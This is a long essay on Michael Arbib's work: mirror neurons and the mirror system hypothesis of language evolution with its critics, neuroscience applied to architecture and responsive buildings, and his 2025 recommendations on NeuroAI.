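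Researchers can rarely record from single cells in people, so they looked for a human mirror system indirectly. Luciano Fadiga and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex of people watching an action, and found stronger responses in the muscles they would have used to perform it. In a 1996 study, Scott Grafton, Arbib, Fadiga and Rizzolatti used PET, which maps blood flow in the brain, to scan seven people in three conditions: watching an experimenter grasp common objects, imagining grasping the objects, and, as a control, just looking at them. In a companion study, Rizzolatti's group had people actually grasp the objects instead of imagining it.

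Watching a grasp activated part of Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain that neurologists had long associated with speech. Anatomists consider F5 its likely counterpart in monkeys, and Rizzolatti and Arbib saw this coincidence as the clue to the origin of language. The scans were weaker evidence than the recordings. Broca's area has two parts, areas 44 and 45, and Grafton's team found that watching a grasp activated area 45, while imagining one activated area 44, the part that resembles F5. A mirror system should be active in the same place during watching and doing, and even if the scans had shown that, PET cannot show whether the same cells are involved.

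In 2002 Erhan Oztop, then at USC, and Arbib proposed an explanation of how a cell could come to respond to someone else's hand, using what i3S calls the first computational model of mirror neurons. The input to their network is the "hand state", a list of numbers that includes the hand's distance from the object, its speed and the gap between finger and thumb. The simulated monkey first watches its own grasps. Since it knows which grasp it is making, it can learn which sequence of hand states goes with which grasp. These numbers describe the hand relative to the object, so another animal's grasp produces much the same sequence, and the trained network recognises that too. On this account, mirror neurons develop through experience, using a way of learning that the genes supply. Some mirror neurons in real monkeys respond to the tearing of paper, which evolution can hardly have prepared them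 for.

### From grasping to language

Rizzolatti and Arbib started from what Arbib calls parity, the requirement that an utterance in any language must mean roughly the same thing to the hearer as to the speaker. Mirror neurons already provide something like parity for actions. The mirror system hypothesis is that human language evolved from brain systems for making and recognising hand actions.

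In their 1998 paper, Rizzolatti and Arbib suggested how recognizing actions might have turned into communication. An animal that watches an action prepares to perform it too, but inhibition normally stops the movement. Occasionally the watcher makes the first part of the movement anyway, and the animal being watched notices and reacts. Once the watcher learns to make that partial movement on purpose, it can use it as a signal. Monkeys communicate mostly with their faces, but Rizzolatti and Arbib thought the next step required hands, because hands can indicate a third party or show how big something is. Sounds that regularly accompanied the gestures would then take on their meanings.

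Arbib (2005), in *From monkey-like action recognition to human language*, set out seven stages. *How the Brain Got Language* (2012) develops the sequence at book length and gives more prominence to pantomime, which has its own row here:

| Stage | What is new | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Control of the hand by sight | Monkeys, apes, humans |
| Mirror system | Recognition of others' grasps | Monkeys, apes, humans |
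| Simple imitation | Copying a task after long exposure | Apes, humans |
| Complex imitation | Copying a new performance quickly, as variants of familiar actions | Humans |
| Pantomime | Acting something out to communicate it | Humans, with traces in apes |
| Protosign | Agreed gestures, with no limit on new ones | Human ancestors |
| Protospeech | Agreed sounds | Human ancestors |
| Language | Grammar and a large vocabulary | Humans |

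Pantomime leads to protosign because it is ambiguous. Flapping the arms could mean either "bird" or "flying", so a group that needs to tell them apart must agree on a further gesture. That gesture may look like neither, and by using it the group discovers that a symbol can be arbitrary.

The last stage is the most controversial, because Arbib attributes it almost entirely to culture. In his view, early *Homo sapiens* had a "language-ready" brain before they had language, much as they had brains capable of mathematics before mathematics existed. Early utterances stood for whole situations. One might have meant opening a door, with no part that meant "door". People gradually broke such utterances into pieces, and the ways they found to recombine them became grammar. As evidence that even basic categories may be inventions, Arbib points out that the West African language Igbo has just eight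 adjectives. The hypothesis also explains why deaf children learn a signed language as easily as hearing children learn a spoken one.

### The critics

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2005 article with commentaries by other researchers. The neurologists Anna Barrett, Anne Foundas and Kenneth Heilman objected that brain damage can take away skilled hand movements and leave language intact, or the reverse. They found no report of a patient who lost such movements from damage to Broca's area alone. They also doubted that monkeys have any counterpart to area 45, the part of Broca's area that was active when Grafton's subjects watched a grasp. Arbib answered that regions that are now separate may still share an evolutionary history. The reply is fair because his claim was about ancestry, but it also means that evidence from patients can hardly count against the hypothesis.

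The linguist Derek Bickerton was ruder, calling the theory "a smoke-and-mirrors version of language evolution". He asked whether Arbib had ever played charades, where people with a full language and a set of agreed signals still often fail to guess a film title. He also had a good argument about how utterances were broken up. Arbib had imagined two whole utterances about fire that happen to contain a similar piece, which people then take to mean "fire". Bickerton objected that the same piece would also turn up in utterances that have nothing to do with fire, and that anyone who could pick out the idea of fire could have just given it a name.

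Bickerton also pointed out that somebody must invent a thing before anyone can imitate it. Arbib replied that trial and error produces new skills easily, and that the hard part is keeping them. Chimpanzees accumulate few skills, whereas complex imitation lets humans build up a stock of them. A 2013 study he did with Nicolas Fay and Simon Garrod later gave him experimental support on charades. Participants had to communicate emotions, objects and actions to a partner without using language. Gesture worked better and faster than vocal sounds, and adding sounds to gesture brought no further improvement. The participants were modern adults who already had language, so the result supports the choice of gesture over sound more than it shows what our ancestors could do.

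The theory is still weakest in explaining speech. *The Structural Effects of Modality on the Rise of Symbolic Language* (2018) objects that it contains no working mechanism for turning gestures into vocal signs. Arbib had argued that a rich system of gestures created pressure for better control of the voice, but this explains why such control would be useful, not how it arose. He has also proposed that connections from the gesture system spread to the areas that control the voice. That would provide a mechanism, but there is little direct evidence for it. In 2005 he had conceded that protosign may have had no great head start over protospeech. This brings him closer to researchers who think gesture and voice developed together from the beginning, a position that *Disentangling Pantomime From Early Sign in a New Sign Language* (2021) contrasts with "gesture-first" theories.

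Gregory Hickok, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, attacked mirror neuron research as a whole in *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014). He mainly disputed the idea that we understand an action by simulating it in our own motor system. He noted that people with damage to that system can often still understand actions, and that everyone understands many actions they cannot perform. Arbib replied in a 2015 review, "The Myth of 'The Myth of Mirror Neurons'", that the myth belonged to popular accounts and that the research literature had always included other brain regions. His later work fits that description better than the 1998 paper, which argued that individuals recognise others' actions because watching them produces the same pattern in the premotor cortex as performing them.

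### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,054 papers on mirror neurons and found that annual output peaked at 307 in 2013 and then declined. They still consider the field active, with growing interest in clinical uses and brain-computer interfaces. Publication counts measure interest, so they can't settle whether Hickok was right.

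Arbib has since abandoned much of the position that Hickok attacked. In *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, Arbib and Cuccio (2026) state that we don't need mirror neurons to recognise actions. They cite a brain-scanning study in which people watched silent videos of a man, a monkey and a dog. Biting by any of the three activated the viewers' mirror system. So did the man talking, but not the dog barking, although the viewers could presumably see what the dog was doing. On this view, mirror neurons enrich our perception of actions that we can perform ourselves.

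The paper, written with the Italian philosopher of language Valentina Cuccio, also renames the theory the "Beyond the Mirror" hypothesis, because mirror neurons "play little role" in it. The theory emphasizes abilities that monkeys lack, above all complex imitation and pantomime. The new name is more accurate, but the theory loses an advantage. The discovery of mirror neurons in Parma had given the old idea that language began with gesture a specific place in the brain and a kind of cell to look for. Without that emphasis, the case rests more on comparisons between living species and on experiments with gesture. Arbib has worked on both. At USC he and his students modelled how two apes can shape a gesture between them, as when a mother learns to respond to the start of her infant's tug and the infant learns that the start is enough.

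Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about pantomime by another route. *Pantomimic fossils in modern human communication* (2021) argues that language evolved from a system of pantomime that relied mainly on gesture but also used the voice, and that this system survives in how people communicate today. Arbib's emphasis on culture has also held up well. In 2025 Inbal Arnon and colleagues proposed a "biocultural" framework for the origin of language in *Science*. Arbib and Cuccio now say only that breaking up whole utterances was one way words could have formed, which concedes part of Bickerton's point.

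Arbib retired from USC in 2016 and gave the university his papers on 25 May of that year. They fill 136 boxes and include much from his time at Amherst. Two online guides, one on the Online Archive of California and the other USC's own, describe the same collection. The boxes are stored off-site, and readers have to request them in advance.

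## Neuroscience for architects, and a return to AI, since 2003

Arbib taught a course at USC called "Brain Theory and Artificial Intelligence", in which students usually modelled some part of an animal's brain. In 2003 he had what he described to Arts and Mind Lab as a "strange idea", and asked the students to design a brain for a room instead. While an animal's brain deals with the world outside its body, the room's brain would deal with the people inside it. The students came up with some interesting designs, but Arbib did nothing more with them for about seven years.

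He took the idea up again around 2010, when he became involved with the Academy of Neuroscience for Architecture (ANFA), an organisation in La Jolla, California, that brings together architects and brain scientists. He joined its board, served as vice-president, and by about 2018 was coordinating its advisory council. i3S lists two later posts in San Diego, as adjunct professor of psychology at the University of California and as a contributing member of the architecture faculty at the NewSchool of Architecture and Design.

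ANFA was mainly interested in how people experience buildings. In a 2014 conference talk, *The Challenge of Adapting Neuroscience to the Needs of Architecture*, Arbib added two questions: what happens in architects' brains when they design, and how a building might have a brain of its own. He calls the study of the second neuromorphic architecture.

### Finding the way through a library

Arbib illustrated how people experience buildings with the Seattle Public Library, whose central building opened in 2004. It won awards, but visitors got lost in it. Laura Carlson and colleagues discussed the library in a 2010 paper, "Getting Lost in Buildings", and attributed such problems to the layout, the mental maps that visitors form, and differences in visitors' strategies and abilities. The paper is cognitive science without brain research, and Arbib discussed it alongside what neuroscientists know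 about the hippocampus.

People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to remember events. In rats it contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot, so together they signal where it is. But an animal that knows where it is still needs to work out how to get elsewhere. In 1998 Arbib and three colleagues published a model that adds other brain regions. The parietal cortex picks out affordances, the actions that the surroundings allow, such as walking through a gap. The premotor cortex selects one of these actions. A "world graph" stores known places as points and the routes between them as links.

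Suppose a visitor at the entrance wants to reach a reading room upstairs. Place cells signal "entrance", and the graph has a route from there by escalator, so the escalator is the next goal. The visitor sees clear floor between the desks and walks across it. On arrival, the place cells signal the new position and the graph supplies the next goal. If the escalator only runs upwards, that link works in one direction, so the visitor still has to learn a different route back to the entrance.

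The model also implies that blind people need more intermediate points, closer together, because they can't see the clear floor or spot the escalator from across a hall. *From Neural Space to Physical Space*, a 2018 conference abstract by Arbib, Ngoon and Janes, cites two studies that fit this. Passini and Proulx found in 1988 that blind people made more decisions along a route than sighted people and needed information at more points, but could still get through complex buildings that were new to them. For a 2012 thesis, Folska asked blind people to sketch maps of a familiar route, and all of them preferred touch to hearing as a source of information. The practical advice is to provide plenty of different things to touch, which an architect could have got from the two studies alone. The model explains why the spacing of the cues matters, but a designer would still have to find the right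 spacing by testing it with blind people.

### How Utzon designed the Opera House

Arbib's first source on the design process was the Swiss architect Peter Zumthor, who wrote that half-forgotten memories give him images in which everything is new. Zumthor also stressed that he has to start from functional and technical requirements and make a satisfying whole out of countless details.

His next case was the Sydney Opera House. A journal had asked him to review a paper that offered a neuroscientific theory of design and illustrated it with the work of the building's Danish architect, Jørn Utzon. Arbib found that the paper's account of how Utzon worked was fictional. He looked into the real history and discovered that a schoolmate he had not seen for fifty years, Rick Leplastrier, had worked with Utzon as a young architect. They met again, and Arbib used what he learned in an essay on design.

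Utzon won the competition in 1957 with drawings of curved roof shells that nobody knew how to build. Several years later he redrew the shells as pieces of one sphere, which allowed the builders to cast the ribs from repeated segments. A theory of his creativity therefore has to explain years of revision under engineering constraints as well as the first image. Arbib hoped only to illuminate "at least some aspects" of it, which is about as much as the evidence allows, because nobody recorded Utzon's brain activity and one famous building can't show how architects in general work.

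### Buildings with brains

Arbib describes a neuromorphic building as an inside-out animal. The building has sensors, a "brain" and effectors (the parts that act), but the environment it responds to is inside it. The simplest case is a thermostat, which uses a feedback loop like a steam governor's.

Ada was much more ambitious. A team led by the neuroscientists Rodney Douglas and Paul Verschure built this interactive space for the Swiss National Exhibition of 2002, where it had over 550,000 visitors. It worked in a loop:

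1. Ada located and identified visitors by vision, sound and touch. Its hexagonal floor tiles could sense people moving across them.
2. A control system based partly on artificial neural networks processed these signals. It also had internal states that the designers called emotions.
3. The tiles changed colour to draw visitors together into groups that Ada could play with, while light and computer-composed sound expressed its internal state.
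4. The visitors moved in response, and the sensors picked up their new positions.

Ada only had to entertain passing visitors, so its mistakes mattered little, but a home has to work every day. Tricia Ngoon, a doctoral student in cognitive science, took Arbib's 2017 course at UC San Diego, and her course project led to the design of an apartment for a blind resident. The designer Eric Janes was the third author on the work.

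Arbib and colleagues begin a design with what the building should do for its occupants, whereas architects often begin with the site and the building's overall shape. They then choose the sensors, the effectors and the computation that links them, a network they call the "neural space". They start on the floor plan only when they have a first version of this network, and the plan may then require changes to it.

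In the apartment, the kitchen should help the resident remember where things are and which step of a recipe comes next. To help with a soup, for example, it would need sensors that register which shelf the salt is on and when the pot went on the stove. Its "brain" would store these facts and keep track of the recipe. When the soup had simmered long enough, the kitchen would use a sound or a spoken message to prompt the resident to add the salt, and would indicate where it was. Once the sensors registered that the salt had moved, the kitchen would go on to the next step.

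Arbib's USC students had designed a different kitchen that would watch a cook and offer advice. It would recognise the cook's actions with a subsystem based on mirror neurons. Even a novice would soon tire of being told things they had already mastered, so the kitchen would also learn what the cook could do unaided and look for frustration in the cook's face and voice. The students simulated parts of the kitchen's "brain" but only sketched the room.

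It is unclear how much of this needs neuroscience. Ordinary engineering is enough to track a salt cellar and play a message, and Arbib leaves open whether brain research will influence buildings directly or only through AI methods it once inspired. Neuroscience more clearly helps in working out what a blind cook needs help with. Reliability is a more immediate problem. Jean Nouvel's Institut du Monde Arabe in Paris has a wall of light-sensitive diaphragms that control the sunlight inside, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. So many diaphragms broke down that the wall needed expensive rebuilding.

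### The book and the Baukultur conversation

Arbib brought the three questions together in *When Brains Meet Buildings* (2021), a book of almost 700 pages from Oxford University Press. According to the publisher's description on the bookseller Wisepress's site, the book grew out of a decade of conversations with architects. It covers perception, memory, emotion, atmosphere and buildings with brains. It also discusses an "architecture-ready brain", a counterpart to the language-ready brain of his earlier work. The review that booksellers quote begins by listing these topics, which gives little indication of how persuasive the book is.

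Other specialists' objections are easier to find in a conversation that *The Plan Journal* published about *Baukultur*, a German word that means both the culture of building and the building of that culture. European culture ministers had called for more of it in a declaration they adopted in Davos in 2018. The conversation is a shortened version of Arbib's 2019 essay on the subject, with comments by Ellard and other co-authors between his paragraphs.

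The architectural historian Harry Francis Mallgrave asked what would happen when a government decided to control people's lighting and temperature, and "Who controls whom?" Arbib replied that the same technology could adjust a room to each person, including people who are old or blind. He had answered Sheldon Wolin in much the same way in 1978. Neither reply settles who has control, because a room can suit its occupant perfectly while somebody else controls it. He answered better on privacy, saying that every device should come with clear documentation of what data it passes on, and with default settings that favour the user's privacy over the interests of companies and governments.

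Colin Ellard, a neuroscientist who studies how people respond to cities, worried that each gain in comfort also detached people a little from their surroundings and from each other. Central heating, for example, freed them from chopping wood and watching the weather. The architect Bob Condia asked what people would have left to do once AI satisfied their whims in advance. The Singapore firm WOHA was designing a leisure attraction that would record guests' preferences before they entered, so that two people could visit the same place and have completely different experiences. WOHA's Richard Hassell found this "both exciting and terrifying".

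Sarah Robinson, an architect and writer, raised the most awkward objection for Arbib during a conversation about Kampung Admiralty. This complex by WOHA stacks apartments for older people and a park above a medical centre and a public plaza. "Buddy benches" at the shared entrances encourage residents to come out and talk to their neighbours. Robinson pointed out that the benches create community without any electronics, and asked what the equivalent of the responsive kitchen would be for a whole community. Arbib praised the complex as a system of systems but did not name an equivalent. The closest of his own examples was Ada, which got visitors at an exhibition to form groups for a few minutes.

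### Pictures and real rooms

Arbib told Arts and Mind Lab that in most studies of how people experience buildings, the subjects look only at photos or graphics, and that a breakthrough would require portable equipment for studying people in actual buildings. A photograph leaves out sound, touch and movement, and gives the viewer no reason to go anywhere. This gap is particularly serious for Arbib because he treats perception as preparation for action.

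In a 2019 study cited in the Baukultur conversation, Zakaria Djebbara and colleagues recorded electrical activity in people's brains as they walked through doorways in virtual reality. Some doorways were too narrow to pass, and early brain responses varied with whether a person could get through. This supports the idea that the brain registers affordances quickly, but an architect can't infer from it whether anyone would enjoy the room beyond.

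Like Arbib, the neurologist Anjan Chatterjee wants better experiments, and in an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society he discussed his paper calling for the field to be based on experimental work. The field has grown, and the *Routledge Handbook of Neuroscience and the Built Environment* (Lavdas, Sussman and Woodworth, 2025) collects 31 chapters on what architects and planners can learn from biology. The book is a sign of interest, but it doesn't settle how far results from studies using pictures apply to real rooms.

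### Back to AI

In October 2024 Arbib co-chaired a public symposium on how humans came to construct their worlds, held for CARTA, a centre for research on human origins. Its topics ranged from birds' nests and stone tools to artificial intelligence. The following month the US National Institutes of Health held a workshop on "NeuroAI", the overlap between neuroscience and AI. Arbib reviewed about half of its talks and made three recommendations in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* (2025), published in *Biological Cybernetics* a month after he turned 85.

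He wants researchers to look for the principles by which brains work, not just fit neural networks to data. Several speakers had promoted "digital twins", networks trained on recordings until they respond like a piece of brain. Arbib thought the term was mostly a new name for computational models, and he cited Jorge Luis Borges's story about a map as large as the country it showed. A perfect copy of a brain could be as hard to understand as the brain. His own system theory gives another reason for caution, since systems that work differently inside can produce the same responses.

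Doris Tsao's work on how macaques recognise faces impressed Arbib most. She found that cells in certain patches of the brain represent a face by its position along 25 dimensions of shape and 25 of appearance. Her finding identifies what the cells encode, which a good prediction of their firing would not do by itself. Arbib also proposed reviving his Brain Operation Database, which he says failed because it lacked the tools that AI can now provide. The revived database would compare models by their parts and principles, alongside existing rankings of how closely each model matches brain recordings.

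This disagreement has grown since. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others released or began building large models of human or mouse brains during the year, and that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars. In November the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether such models can explain the brain or only predict it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Mineault had argued for digital twins at the 2024 workshop.

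Arbib's second recommendation is to study the brain's structure and functions together. The cerebellum, the hippocampus and the cerebral cortex have different cells, connections and ways of learning, and he wants to know why. One handbook he cites contains circuit diagrams for 50 brain regions. Engineers might need a different chip to imitate each region efficiently, or one adaptable design might work for all. Nobody can model everything in full detail, so he suggests modelling one region as a network of neurons and treating the others as schemas, each with a "contract" specifying the schema's inputs and outputs.

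He also recommends studying the varied intelligence of animals, as well as language and reasoning. He considers an animal intelligent if it can survive and reproduce in a complex environment, and he thinks no human has "general intelligence" either. People develop particular skills, and much of what they know is stored in their society, its tools and its documents. The workshop almost ignored the control of movement, which he thinks is much of what brains evolved to do. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), based on a National Science Foundation workshop, has a similar emphasis and recommends designing an AI system's body and controller together. It also says that current AI cannot interact with the physical world, which is too strong now that AI models control working robots.

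Arbib doubts that we can learn much from large language models about how the brain produces language. He argues that such a model writes one word at a time and keeps no separate plan of what it will write, though he allows that it might work the plan out again at every step. But these models normally store intermediate results from earlier words and use them for later ones, and in 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a model choosing a rhyme before it wrote the line leading up to it, which weakens his objection. He is still right on the broader point that such models are built very differently from brains.

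That difference can also count against him. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the original McCulloch-Pitts framework was "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems, yet modern AI descends from it. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that AI has little reason to follow the brain, because digital computers allow a far richer range of mathematical operations than biological circuits do. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, takes a middle position in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He writes that AI's recent achievements owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience in how they work. His citation analysis found a growing but narrow exchange, in which neuroscience borrows mostly tools from AI and AI borrows mostly classical concepts from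 neuroscience.

Arbib could accept much of this. He acknowledged in the Baukultur conversation that the main learning methods existed by the mid-1990s and that deep learning then needed much faster computers and far more data. The case for learning from brains is probably strongest where energy and data are scarce, as in small robots and medical implants, and weakest for language models in data centres. Arbib thinks even the usual comparison of energy use is unfair, because a data centre serves millions of people, so the relevant figure is consumption per person.

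When an editorial by Jean-Marc Fellous and three colleagues called for AI that is explainable and trustworthy, Arbib replied that "humans are neither explainable nor trustworthy".

The paper ends with a page on what Arbib used to call man-machine symbiosis and now calls human-machine symbiosis. He asks whether AI will enrich people's lives or turn more and more of them into outcasts or cogs in AI-dominated workplaces. He calls for a "recalibration of capitalism" and other social systems to protect the dignity of everyone, not just a privileged few, which he says will require a major reorganisation of society. He also points to a legend in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *The Sirens of Titan*, in which creatures build machines to serve all their purposes, then ask the machines to find their highest purpose and learn that they have none.

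The worry is reasonable, but Arbib says the details are outside the paper's scope. In the 1970s he had proposed logs of every data transfer and inspectors who could read a program. He proposes nothing as definite here about who should own AI systems or how people who lose their jobs to them should live.
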